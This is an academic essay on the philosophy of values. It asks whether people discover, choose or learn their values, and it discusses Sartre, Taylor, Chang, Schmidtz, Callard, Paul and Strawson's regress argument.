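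To find out whether she always had a value, a person has to look at what she did before she approved of it. If the accountant once stayed late at her tennis club to work out why the bar takings were £12 short, she has some reason to think she cared about honest books before she realized it. Researchers can get better evidence by measuring people's values twice, years apart, because the results don't depend on memory.

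## The view that values are chosen

Frankfurt thinks the mother who can't give up her child learns something that was already true of her. Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, denied that people have such a nature to discover. A craftsman who makes a paper-knife knows beforehand what it is for, so its purpose exists before the knife does. Sartre, an atheist, thought that no God designed people, so they have no purpose or nature to consult. In his view, they exist first and then make themselves into something by what they do. For example, he thought a man becomes a coward by giving way, not by having a cowardly temperament, and can stop being one.

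### The student's dilemma

A pupil came to Sartre for advice. His brother had been killed in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted badly to avenge him. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans and was quarrelling with his mother, who lived alone with the pupil and had no other consolation. He could stay and help her to live, and everything he did for her would certainly help. Or he could go to England and join the Free French, which would serve a whole nation, but he might be held indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or spend the war filling in forms.

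Bratman used this example to argue that a person's judgments may not settle what to do. Sartre drew the much broader conclusion that people invent their values. He began by arguing that no moral doctrine could decide for the student. Under Christian teaching, the student should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but he would still have to decide whether he owes more love to his mother or to his fellow fighters, and which road is harder. Under Kant's ethics, he should never treat people merely as means, but he risks treating those who fight on his behalf that way if he stays, and his mother if he goes.

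The student proposed to follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre replied that the student couldn't measure his feelings before acting on them. A man may say he loves a friend enough to give up a certain sum of money for him, but he can't prove it until he does. Likewise, the student could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying, so he couldn't use the strength of his love to decide. He couldn't hand the decision to an adviser either. If he consulted a priest who supported the Resistance, he would already know roughly what the priest would say. Sartre told him: "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

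One hard case doesn't show that people invent all their values, since most decisions are easier than this one. Sartre's wider argument is that nothing guides a person until he has interpreted it. Sartre describes a Jesuit he met in prison, who had grown up poor, been unhappy in love and failed a military examination at twenty-two. The man took these setbacks as a sign that God wanted him to enter religious life. He could equally have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary, so Sartre held him entirely responsible for his interpretation.

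### Taylor's reply

The philosopher Charles Taylor answered Sartre in *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which Watson included in his collection *Free Will*. Taylor calls a choice of values radical if it rests on no reasons. He grants that Sartre's student may eventually have to make a radical choice between his two values if he can't say which claim is higher. But Taylor denies that the student could have acquired those values by radical choice.

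The student's dilemma is agonizing because his mother and his country both have a serious claim on him before he decides anything. If his own choice gave these claims their force, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of the claims no longer applied. He could also make buying an ice cream an agonizing dilemma, and then decide that it wasn't one. People can't do either, so Taylor concludes that the student's dilemma is evidence against Sartre.

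Taylor then considers an easier case, in which a man must choose between staying with his sick mother and taking a holiday on the Riviera. He ought to stay, although he is free to go. If Sartre is right, the man's choice must create this obligation, and Taylor examines how it might.

The man might think about both options and then simply find himself staying, but that is barely a choice. Or he might become more and more convinced that he owes it to his mother to stay, in which case he has recognized an obligation rather than created one. To choose, he must feel the pull of both options and assent to one. The pull of the Riviera is easy to explain, but he can't yet feel that he owes it to his mother to stay, because his choice is supposed to create that obligation. He can only compare how attractive the options are, and if he then calls staying his duty, he is presenting a preference as a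 moral judgment. If he disregards the attractions as well, he is choosing without regard to anything, and Taylor doubts that this would still be a choice.

Taylor also thinks Sartre relies on a value nobody has chosen. Sartre calls people cowards if they make excuses to avoid facing their freedom, and he plainly thinks it better for people to choose while acknowledging that they are free. He bases this judgment on what he believes human life is like, and his own decision doesn't make it true.

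### How a defender of Sartre can answer

The argument about cancelling a claim is incomplete, because people can create obligations that they can't cancel. Suppose a man promises to be best man at a friend's wedding and then, having muddled the dates, promises to drive his sister to hospital on the same day. His own choices produced both claims, but he can't end the dilemma by cancelling one of them. This helps Sartre only a little, though, because the promises bind the man only if other people rely on them and it matters whether people keep their word, and he chose neither.

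Sartre's lecture suggests a better reply. He says that a conscious decision to marry or join a party is probably "a manifestation of a prior and more spontaneous decision". Perhaps the student made himself a devoted son through years of small acts, and made himself a patriot in the same way. Both claims would then already bind him when he has to choose, and he couldn't cancel either just by saying so, because he would have to undo what he had made of himself. A defender could likewise say that the mother in Frankfurt's example failed to carry out her plan to give up her child because it conflicted with a much older choice.

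This reply explains why the student can't cancel his values at will, but it raises Taylor's question about the earlier decision. A boy of four loves his mother without having compared her with anything, which is hardly a decision. If he had reasons for it, he already held some values before he chose. If he had none, he seems no more responsible for his love than for his height. In *Being and Nothingness*, which Taylor quotes, Sartre accepted that the fundamental choice has no reasons behind it, and he called it absurd because all reasons come into being through it.

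Sartre denied that such a choice is capricious. People have to respond to their situations in some way, and refusing to choose is also a choice. He compared moral choice to painting. Nobody can say in advance what a painter ought to paint, but this doesn't make a Picasso painting irresponsible, and its values appear in the coherence of the finished work.

The comparison with painting is more promising than the word "invent", because it suggests that values can arise as people act and still not be arbitrary. But a painter who covers a patch of red because it deadens the rest of the canvas is responding to what she sees. She didn't decide that the red would look wrong there. If people make their values as painters make pictures, they need some sense of better and worse while they are doing it, which a radical choice rules out.

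Sartre argued, however, that people who realize that values depend on themselves can consistently will only freedom, including the freedom of others, as the foundation of those values. If this argument succeeds, people don't choose their most basic value. Korsgaard later argued similarly that everyone who acts must value their own humanity. Sartre promised an "ethics of authenticity" and worked on it in notebooks in 1947 and 1948, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Paul Sartre*, he abandoned the project.

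### Putting a value into words

Taylor's own position depends on strong evaluation, his term for judging desires as higher or lower, noble or base. He doesn't conclude that people simply find their values ready-made.

Someone who puts off lunch so that she can both swim and eat is only weighing her desires. She sees nothing wrong with wanting to eat now, and she waits only because of how her day happens to be arranged. By contrast, a soldier who is tempted to run away may refuse because running would be cowardly. Running away conflicts with being brave because bravery partly consists in not giving in to such impulses, not because of his circumstances. He judges his desire to run by the kind of person it would make him, and his wanting to run doesn't show that running would be good.

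Taylor's main example is a man who struggles with overeating. He sees the struggle as a matter of dignity. He wants to be someone whose appetites follow his higher aspirations, and he finds it degrading when they control him instead. A friend tries to persuade him that only his overall satisfaction is at stake. The friend argues that too much cake isn't worth it because it raises his cholesterol, makes him fat and will stop him enjoying other things. The friend explains the talk of degradation as a leftover from childhood, when the man feared punishment or the loss of his parents' love.

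If the man comes to agree, he still wants to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor thinks this is now a different desire, because he no longer wants to stop for the sake of his dignity. His shame has gone or turned into something else. Redescribing a brown table, by contrast, would not change the table. Taylor calls descriptions of one's own values *articulations*. They put a previously vague sense of what matters into words, and change that sense in the process.

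An articulation can still be wrong. Taylor points out that the friend may be the deceived one, perhaps because he lacks the nerve to look at his own life in terms of dignity. He may even secretly admire clear-headed calculation as nobler than comfortable illusion, which would itself be a strong evaluation.

Taylor offers no procedure for telling who is right, but the overeater's reaction to good news about his health would be some evidence. If he cared only about his health, he should be relieved to hear from a doctor that his heart was sound and he could eat all the cake he liked. If he still hated seeing himself finish a whole cake, the friend's description would have left something out. This wouldn't settle the matter, since the friend could say that the old fear had not quite gone.

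A harder problem is that describing a person's values in a certain way may make the description true. If the man accepts the friend's view completely, his shame disappears and the view fits him, but if he rejects it, his shame remains and the language of dignity fits him. Taylor accepts that there is no neutral language for comparing the two. A person who questions his deepest values has to return to his unformed sense of what is important and stay open to new ways of describing it, much as a philosopher struggles with a question she knows is badly framed. Taylor thinks people are responsible for their values because they can always re-examine them, not because they chose them.

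This view fits the way people argue about their lives better than Sartre's or Frankfurt's. The overeater can get his values wrong, as Frankfurt says, but his attempts to understand them also help make them what they are. The view doesn't settle what he should do if he looks again as carefully as he can and both descriptions still seem adequate. Choice may have a role in that case, even if it can't create values from the beginning.

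### Chang on commitments that create reasons

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) gives choice a more limited role than Sartre does. She asks us to imagine a woman visiting a man, Harry, in hospital. He is heavily sedated, his bedpan is full and no nurses are in sight. If she and Harry are only seeing each other casually, she may think the bedpan is the nurses' problem, but if she has committed herself to him, she may see the full bedpan as an urgent reason to empty it herself.

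Chang asks how a commitment could make this difference. The commitment she has in mind isn't a promise, because the woman could commit herself to Harry without his knowing. It also isn't the belief that Harry is special, since other people could believe that on the same evidence without being committed to him.

Chang also denies that the commitment is one of Bratman's self-governing policies. If Harry's needs don't already give the woman special reasons, a policy of treating them as reasons is a kind of pretence. If they do, the policy doesn't explain why they do. Bratman could reply that the woman isn't pretending when her other reasons leave open how much weight to give Harry's needs, because there is no correct weight to misrepresent.

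On Chang's account, the woman *wills* Harry's needs to be reasons for her, and this can make them reasons. Chang compares this to giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a short way to say "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" can decide that "glig" means this, and from then on it has that meaning for her.

Chang distinguishes the reasons people create from "given" reasons, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering, which hold regardless of what anyone wills. In her view, people can create a reason only when their given reasons "run out". This happens when the given reasons don't favour either option, or when they favour one but leave it indeterminate by how much.

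Chang thinks given reasons often fail to favour either option because the two are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Suppose the accountant could stay in auditing or retrain as a mathematics teacher, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for teaching should settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. If she commits herself to auditing, she gains a new reason to stay, and she may then have most reason to do so. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, uses this idea to explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street while others have most reason to teach or go into scuba diving.

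Created reasons also can't change which option is right when given reasons already favour one. For example, the woman might be a cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine, and Harry might need a kidney, but the anaesthetic would dull the creativity her work requires. If her given reasons favour keeping the kidney, committing herself to Harry can strengthen the case for donating it but can't make that the stronger case. For the same reason, a Mafioso can't make it right to shoot his rival in the kneecaps by willing himself a reason to do it.

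Chang can therefore answer part of the charge that she creates reasons from nothing. Harry's need for a kidney already exists, and it is the sort of thing that can be a reason to give him one. Chang doesn't think the woman could make her red shoes a reason to donate a kidney. Both options already have reasons in their favour, so Chang can also say what the choice is made with regard to, which Taylor thought Sartre couldn't do. As for why the woman should commit herself rather than toss a coin, Chang answers that it may be good for people to settle such things through their own agency.

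But Chang says it is misguided to ask why she should commit herself to Harry's needs rather than the alternative, just as it would be misguided to ask what reason the teacher has to give "glig" one meaning rather than another. The comparison is weak here because the meaning of a made-up word matters very little, whereas the woman may be about to lose a kidney. Her given reasons make her decision permissible, but only her will gives one side extra weight.

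Some implications of Chang's view are hard to accept. Chang agrees that the Mafioso has *more* reason to shoot after willing it than he had before. She also thinks that a wife who has committed herself to a husband who beats her has less reason to leave than she would without the commitment, though she still has most reason to leave. Many people would say that such a commitment gives her no reason to stay. In a later paper, *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that the power to create reasons seems mysterious, and argues that we can't explain it by appealing to social practices, principles or values.

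Taylor's point about cancelling applies here too, because Chang accepts that a person can end a commitment by ceasing to will it. She replies that leaving can still have serious drawbacks. Harry will have come to rely on the woman, and his expectations give her reasons that she can't will away. When nobody relies on a commitment, as with a teenager's devotion to a distant celebrity, ending it has very few drawbacks. So when someone wants to leave, the given reasons that have developed around the commitment may be much of what keeps her in it.

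Commitment is also different from caring. Chang describes an unhappy wife who despises her husband and has no desire to help him, but remains committed to him because she wills his interests to be reasons for her. The accountant could commit herself to auditing in this way and still be just as bored. She would have a new reason to do her work well, but she wouldn't yet have what she wished for.

### Schmidtz on the aim of having aims

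Social scientists usually assume, as Hume did, that people can't use reason to choose their final ends, the things they want for their own sake. Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that a person can choose a final end for good reasons without any special power to create reasons.

Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, who as a teenager wants a career to devote herself to but doesn't know which. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage aim a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end.

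Schmidtz argues that Kate need not be pursuing surgery only as a means to having a career, because her reason for *choosing* an end can differ from her reason for *pursuing* it. If she had become a surgeon for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to go on. But her aim of settling on a career disappears because she has achieved it, and her reasons for being a surgeon remain. Schmidtz says he encouraged his own love of writing partly because it would help him get an academic job, and he finds it implausible that he would have no desire to write after he retires.

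Schmidtz illustrates the point by imagining that Kate loses her husband in a car accident. She once wanted someone to share her life with, and she chose him. If she had loved him only as a means to having someone to love, she could now look for a replacement. But she can't, because she became devoted to him in particular. Frankfurt, who holds that love isn't voluntary, likewise thinks that a loved one can't be replaced, and Schmidtz agrees that coming to love someone is less an act of will than a process of growing into a commitment.

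Kate also needs a way to decide which end to adopt. Schmidtz thinks she should look for one that will give her plenty to live for. It should be demanding enough to absorb her without overwhelming her, and it should suit her abilities. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it is unlikely to give her the sense of competence that surgery does. If several careers still look equally promising, she should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car should eventually stop comparing cars and buy one.

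In Schmidtz's account, Kate's reason to choose comes from an aim she already has. A critic can ask what justifies that aim. Schmidtz traces it back to the instinct to survive, which nobody chooses. People are more likely to survive if they have something to live for, so the instinct gives them a reason to find ends they care about. Once they have found some, they need to survive to pursue them, so survival becomes a means to those ends as well as something they seek by instinct. Every end in the resulting circle then has a reason behind it. Schmidtz compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations of a building.

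The circle explains how a creature that began with a bare instinct could come to have reasons for all its choices of ends, but it doesn't show that the ends are worth having. A man who lives for a feud with his neighbour may find it absorbing, demanding and well suited to his talents. Schmidtz can criticize some such lives from within. He describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to find anything else important, and who might have had more to live for if he had chosen differently. But Schmidtz claims only that people can be rational in *choosing* their ends, and he leaves aside whether the ends themselves are rational. Taylor would say the man with the feud also has to ask whether his way of life is petty.

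In Schmidtz's terms, the accountant's wish for work that she cares about for its own sake may be a maieutic end. It would give her a reason, based on her current values, to try to acquire a new final value, and she would no longer need the wish once she succeeded. She can decide today to start trying, but Agnes Callard, who thinks choice is the wrong model for acquiring a value, would object that the accountant can't yet see clearly what she would be choosing.

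## The view that values are learned

Suppose a student, Jane, takes a music appreciation course because she wants to come to love classical music, which mostly bores her now. She promises herself chocolate for finishing a symphony, arranges to meet a friend at concerts so that she can't back out and see a film instead, and pinches herself to stay awake. If this works, she will have a final value she lacks today. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks Jane will have *learned* to value music, through work whose point she couldn't fully see when she began.

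### Callard's dilemma

It is hard to see how a person could give herself a new value. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, presents this puzzle as a dilemma, adapted from Galen Strawson's argument against moral responsibility. Suppose Jane comes to love music. If she does so because she already values being cultured and thinks a cultured person would love music, she has only worked out what her existing values require, and hasn't really changed. If her love of music doesn't follow from anything she already values, it comes to her by accident or through other people's influence, so she has changed but didn't bring about the change herself.

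It doesn't help if Jane has to overcome a dislike. Suppose she has always despised concert-goers and now realizes that being cultured would mean becoming one. She could give up either her contempt or her desire to be cultured. If she gives up her contempt because she cares more about being cultured, her existing values determined her choice. If nothing she values favours either course, which one she takes is a matter of luck.

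Callard thinks the same problem arises for Sartre's student if he makes himself a devoted son by choosing his mother over the Free French. His choice is arbitrary unless he already cared about his mother, and if he did, we have to ask how he came to care, which leads back to the regress of self-creation.

Jane can't acquire the value just by approving of it, either. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in treating valuing as several attitudes at once. Someone who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and thinks these responses are warranted. Callard's mother values opera, so it would make sense for her to travel to Bayreuth at great expense. Callard only believes that opera is valuable, and her friends would be mystified if she made the trip.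 Similarly, Jane may conclude that she ought to value music and still only believe that it is valuable.

### Aspiration

In many deliberate changes, a person only works out what follows from values they already hold. Callard was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, who always cooked with meat. She decided that refusing it made her a bad guest and that a good guest would enjoy the food as well as eat it, so she tried to learn to like meat. She calls this kind of change self-cultivation. She could see from the start why liking meat would be good, because she already valued hospitality.

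Her decision to study classics was different. She could see something good in the life of a classicist, but if asked what it was, she would have said something vague about fulfilment. She translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see the value of what she was doing only as she worked, for instance when she felt grateful to the generations of scribes who had copied the texts. She calls this kind of change aspiration.

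Jane is also an aspirant. Perhaps a passage at a concert once held her attention for a minute, and she suspected there was more in it than she could hear. Callard accepts that an accident can start the process, as when someone happens to be in Osaka and eats unusually well. But the accident doesn't explain the years of effort that turn his interest in food into a passion, and he needn't have had an earlier value that required the passion. He partly appreciates good food, senses that his appreciation is incomplete, and works to improve it. Callard thinks the dilemma overlooks people in this position, who have a value only in part.

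Aspirants depend on other people for judgments they are trying to learn to make themselves. A patient can leave medical knowledge to her doctor because she already knows that she wants to be well, but Jane is trying to learn what is good about music, so she can't leave that knowledge to her teacher. She relies on his judgment for now and tries to need it less each term.

Callard agrees with Watson that nobody can step outside all their values at once. But she points out that the sailors in Neurath's image, who must rebuild their boat at sea, don't have to keep to the original design. They could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship.

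### Proleptic reasons

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names two of Callard's students Jane and Brad. Brad only wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without understanding music. Jane also wants a good grade, but would turn down any way of getting one that didn't help her appreciate music.

Suppose Brad and Jane both sit down to listen to a symphony for their class. Brad is listening for the grade, but Jane's reason is harder to state. If she says she is listening because music is valuable in itself, she claims a greater love of music than she has. If she says she is listening for the grade, she sounds like Brad. If she gives both as separate reasons, she describes a music lover who also wants a grade, and it would be strange for a music lover to take this class.

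Callard concludes that Jane acts on a single reason with two "faces", which she calls a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason. The proximate face is whatever appeals to Jane now, such as the grade. The distal face is the value that the person she is trying to become would see in music. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard describes a proleptic reason as an "acknowledgedly defective variant" of a more standard one. Jane acknowledges the defect, because she is embarrassed that grades matter to her and is trying to become someone who listens without needing them.

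Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, uses such cases to argue against internalism, the view that what people have reason to do depends on what they could arrive at by reasoning from their present desires. Jane could reason flawlessly from her present desires without coming to love music, because she has to listen to some first.

### The later self as the standard

In the dilemma, Jane's earlier and later selves must be connected, so that the change isn't random, but her later self must also have a value that doesn't depend on her earlier ones. Callard argues that these requirements conflict only if the earlier self has to set the standards for the later one. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, compares shaping one's life to making a promise, which gives one's later self a new reason to act. But the same dilemma arises when we ask why Jane made the promise.

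Callard reverses the relation, so that the later Jane, who loves music, sets the standard and the present Jane tries to live up to it. Suppose Jane spends the autumn memorizing composers' dates and the spring singing in a choir. Years later she can tell that the choir taught her to hear how the parts fit together and that the dates taught her very little. She is judging her efforts by an appreciation of music that she didn't have when she made them. Her love of music is a new value because this standard didn't come from her old ones, and the change is her own work because she reached the standard through her own efforts.

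Jane goes to choir practice because of what she wants and half understands now. Callard claims that Jane's later, fuller understanding is what makes this reason a good one, but doesn't think it causes Jane's earlier actions.

### Why wanting to love music is not enough

Jane wants to want to listen to music, but this second-order desire does not by itself explain the chocolate, the pinching and the class, because it faces the same dilemma as her love of music. People who cultivate themselves also have second-order desires. When Callard visited her relatives, she wanted to want meat, and this desire served the hospitality she already valued. If Jane's second-order desire similarly serves her wish to be cultured, her love of music follows from an old value. If it is based on nothing, it seems to be a whim.

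In the interview with Marshall, Callard adds that Jane's dissatisfaction with her motives is "not just another desire" but an attempt to acquire one. She compares Jane to a moving arrow. She thinks listing the arrow's position at each instant would leave out its motion, and listing Jane's desires at each moment would leave out that she is changing. This comparison is less convincing, because a desire can last for years. Throughout the course, Jane could want to love music, and that desire could help explain every step she takes.

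A better argument is that Jane's second-order desire may be mistaken. Suppose that in September she thinks loving music means being swept away by grand tunes. By the next summer she loves string quartets and hardly cares about being swept away. Judged by her September desire, she has failed to get what she wanted, but she would more naturally say that she hadn't understood what loving music could be. Taylor's overeater may likewise come to see his values differently by finding better words for them, though Jane does it mainly by listening to music.

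Jane is still divided between concerts and the cinema, so she isn't wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt held that to love oneself is to love wholeheartedly whatever one loves. Payne (2026) points out in *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?* that, by this definition, a child who aspires to be a concert pianist doesn't love herself if she wants to play with her friends while wishing she wanted to practise. Yet working to make something of oneself looks like a clear case of self-love.

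Payne suggests that wholeheartedness is an ideal, and that progress towards it is already a form of self-love. He cites Frankfurt's concession that even someone who loves nothing can show self-love by taking steps towards loving something. This works for aspirants whose conflict ends when they succeed. But suppose the pianist grows up to love both her work and her children, and remains torn between them. She has succeeded in her aspiration, but she may be further from wholeheartedness than if she had never learned to play.

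### Paul and Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

Other philosophers have asked whether it can be rational to choose an experience that will change one's values. In her book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul argues that the usual way of making rational decisions breaks down in such cases. Suppose Jane thinks the course has a 60 percent chance of making her love music. In decision theory, the value of enrolling is then

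0.6 × L + 0.4 × B

where L is the value of a life in which she loves music and B is the value of a dull year with nothing to show for it. She knows what boredom is like, so she can estimate B. She can't estimate L in the same way, because she has never loved music. A friend who went through the same change may tell her that it was worth 50 points, but that is a music lover's estimate. By Jane's present values, a life full of concerts might be worth less than one full of films.

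Becoming a parent is the standard example. When Payne told a former teacher that he was expecting a child, the teacher called parenthood "something that is rational to do after the fact". As Payne explains Paul's view, the decision falls outside what we can assess as rational, so it isn't irrational either.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had reached a similar conclusion by comparing decisions of different sizes. In *Big Decisions* (2017), first published in 2006, she suggests that decision theory works for medium-sized decisions but not for very small or very large ones, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. The Oxford University Press blog (2021) illustrates small decisions with a shopper who faces a row of identical boxes of corn flakes, has no reason to prefer any of them, and just picks one.

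Ullmann-Margalit says that a person "opts" when she knowingly makes an irreversible decision that will transform her, such as marrying, emigrating or having a child, and the life she turned down continues to matter to her. She contrasts opting with converting, in which a new conviction takes hold of someone, and with drifting, in which someone slides into a new life without noticing that there was a decision to make. Someone who opts has one set of reasons before the change and another after it, and Ullmann-Margalit thinks it would be arbitrary to judge the decision by either set alone. Pettigrew's weighted average is one way to take both into account.

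Callard accepts that aspiring is usually not the best way to satisfy one's current preferences. She disagrees with Paul and Ullmann-Margalit about what makes a change rational. As John Schwenkler observes in his review for The Philosophers' Magazine, both assume that a person decides to be changed and the change then follows. Callard thinks we should assess the whole process of learning. Jane's values change gradually after she enrols, as she understands a little more about music each month and uses what she has learned to decide what to try next.

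Paul suggests that a person can still choose rationally by acting on a higher-order preference for having new preferences. Callard objects that this preference is "paradoxically promiscuous", because it gives a person the same reason to have a child as to emigrate. It would also give Jane as much reason to take up falconry as music. Callard's proleptic reasons are more specific, since Jane has glimpsed something particular to music.

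Paul and Callard also disagree about grief. Paul argues that someone who wants a child and can't have one is irrational to grieve, because she can't know what she is missing. If Callard is right, such a person may have spent years coming to appreciate what being a parent would mean, and can grieve for what she already partly understands.

Callard's answer is most convincing when the change is gradual and easy to reverse. Jane can drop the class after three weeks if she has glimpsed nothing more. Prospective parents can learn something by looking after their friends' children, but they eventually have to decide whether to have a child of their own, and they can't reverse a decision to have one. They know more than Paul's argument suggests, but they still can't assign a value to L with much confidence.

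Aspiration is also hard to distinguish from drifting. Callard says that someone who goes to Europe to "find herself" isn't aspiring unless she is looking for something more specific. But Callard counts university students as aspirants even when they have little idea what they will come to value, and she changed her own degree from physics to classics. She explains that universities make this possible by offering beginners many subjects and surrounding them with people who can guide them. If so, whether someone is aspiring or drifting can depend as much on where she is as on what she is trying to do.

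### Whether ordinary motives can do the work

Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values but doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain it. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He deliberately tried to enjoy running and eventually came to love it for its own sake. At first, his other desires gave him enough reason to run. Later, running became easier, and he discovered new pleasures in it, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. It was rational for him to run at every stage, but his reasons changed and multiplied. He thinks the same is true of Jane.

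Callard objects that step-by-step explanations of this kind make the new value a by-product of many separate actions rather than something the person was aiming at. The objection seems right about Jane, who would refuse a good grade if getting it taught her nothing about music. But Katsafanas was also trying to love running itself, so he can answer that a person may aim at a new value for ordinary reasons. Callard would then say that his love of running followed from his old values, but that reply is weaker, because a love of challenge doesn't by itself require anyone to love running.

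Katsafanas also thinks ordinary reasons often combine as Jane's do. A skilled athlete wants to win, but he also wants opponents who might beat him, so he wouldn't be satisfied by defeating children or by handicapping himself with rocks in his socks. We have to consider both desires together to understand whom he wants to play, but nobody thinks he needs a reason with two faces.

People also commonly act without fully understanding their goals. Someone may argue with a friend without realizing that he is doing it partly out of jealousy. Katsafanas points out that Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that she can't yet explain why, and that people she respects love it. These are intelligible reasons for taking a class.

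Callard replies to a similar point by distinguishing Jane's ignorance from a plan with unsettled details. A man who wants an entertaining evening may not have decided between a party and a quiet film, but he knows he should finish his work first, because unfinished work would spoil either one. Jane, by contrast, can't fully explain even why she bought a bus pass, because she bought it to get to class and can't fully explain why she is taking the class. Still, she knows that the class is a good place to find out, and that may be enough to explain why she bought the pass.

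Wolfson (2024) argues in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard misdescribes aspirants. She first says that they partly grasp a value, but her account of their reasons treats this grasp as little more than a placeholder for the full grasp they will have later. As a result, the music student in her example never seems to *want* to listen to music. Wolfson prefers the account in Plato's *Symposium*, where lovers of wisdom are neither wise nor wholly ignorant and desire what they only partly grasp. He also cites Myles Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, on which people learn that something is enjoyable by doing it and coming to enjoy it.

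Wolfson's description is more believable. If a slow movement already gives Jane some pleasure, that pleasure can lead her to the next piece. Callard could reply that the pleasure explains why Jane plays the slow movement again but not why she works at the pieces that bore her. But Jane may reasonably suspect that they contain more of what she enjoyed. In that case, her partial appreciation and her knowledge that it is partial explain most of what Callard uses proleptic reasons to explain. Jane can still learn a new value by her own efforts, so Callard's answer to the dilemma largely survives this criticism.

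Curiosity might also explain what Jane does. Callard answers that people can be curious only about what they think there is to learn, and that education changes what they think that is. Students have to learn some physics before they can ask a physicist's questions. If someone's curiosity grew with every answer and led to questions she couldn't have asked before, Callard would call it aspirational. Critics may take this as a concession, since that kind of curiosity is familiar enough without a theory of proleptic reasons.

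Callard makes a related reply to Schmidtz, whose example of Kate shows how someone can acquire a final end by first wanting a career to devote herself to. Callard asks how Kate chose surgery. She argues that if Kate picked it at random, the new value wasn't her own work, and if surgery served desires Kate already had, she chose it as a means. Callard thinks Kate could instead have gradually come to see the value of surgery. Schmidtz can accept much of this, because he also thinks people grow into their commitments.

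### Whether a future self can guide a present one

Callard holds that only the end of the process fully justifies what an aspirant does, but some aspirants never reach it. Wolfson points out that Callard's first major example is Alcibiades, the ambitious young man in the *Symposium* who feels ashamed of his life when he listens to Socrates but returns to it as soon as he leaves. He never becomes a lover of wisdom. Suppose Jane drops the class in November because her father is ill, and never goes back to music. Jane never becomes the person who could set a standard for her efforts in October, yet those efforts were as sensible as those of a classmate who finished the course.

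One solution is that the value of music guided Jane, since music is valuable whether or not she finishes the course. Callard replies that Jane doesn't respond to this value as a music lover would. Pinching oneself to stay awake is a sign of *not* appreciating music. It makes sense as a response to music's value only as a step towards listening without needing to pinch oneself.

This is true, but to understand the pinching we only need to know what Jane was trying to become. Callard can therefore say that the person Jane *could* have become sets the standard, and drop the idea that the justification comes only once she becomes that person.

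Korsgaard's account of rational action raises a different difficulty. If a rational agent's reasons must guide her choices, as Korsgaard thinks, it is unclear how Jane can follow a standard she hasn't yet grasped. Callard answers that people can follow a standard they grasp imperfectly and come to understand it better as they go. This seems right, since Jane notices when she has stopped listening and turns her attention back to the music, even though she couldn't say exactly what good listening is.

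### Learning to value what is worthless

In the interview with Marshall, Callard says that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiration is a kind of learning and "you cannot learn what is not the case". But a young man who joins a violent gang may go through much of what Jane does. He half sees something admirable in the older members, relies on mentors, is embarrassed that he still flinches, and makes himself do things he dislikes because he believes he will understand them later. Callard has to say that he isn't aspiring, but we can't distinguish his efforts from Jane's without judging what each is coming to value.

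The philosopher Kate Manne complains that Callard neglects the evils of aspiration, and an essay in The Point defends Callard against her. Callard's position is at least consistent, since someone who memorizes a false theory of chemistry hasn't learned chemistry, however hard he worked. But the comparison works only if some values are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, which Frankfurt and Korsgaard deny. Callard's position also means that Jane can't be sure she is aspiring until she can judge whether music is worth loving, and by then she will be judging as someone who loves it, just as the gang member will probably approve of what he has become.

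Callard could instead allow that people can aspire to worthless things, just as they can search for treasure that isn't there. Her answer to the dilemma would still work, because the gang member's values would be new and partly his own doing. She would have to give up the claim that aspiring can't make anyone worse. But she could then hold him responsible for what he worked to become, whereas on her present view she can blame him only for failing to become something better.

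## Whether anyone can be the source of their own values

Even if the young man in the gang is responsible for what he worked to become, we can still ask why he did the work. Perhaps he was fifteen, wanted older men to respect him, and had nobody else to admire. He chose none of that. The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that if we keep asking this kind of question, we will find that nobody is ultimately responsible.

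### Strawson's argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls his reasoning the Basic Argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she values.
2. She is therefore ultimately responsible for what she does only if she is ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
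3. She is ultimately responsible for how she is only if she consciously chose to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had preferences, values or ideals to choose by.
5. To be ultimately responsible for the result, she must be ultimately responsible for those earlier values, so she must have chosen them too.
6. That choice required still earlier values, and so on.
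7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

This is the regress of self-creation. Suppose the accountant does come to love auditing at forty, after two years of deliberate effort. She made the effort because she valued being wholehearted, as she had since a tutor impressed her at twenty. He impressed her because she already admired people who finish what they start. She had picked that up from her grandmother at four, when she had no values by which she could have chosen that influence.

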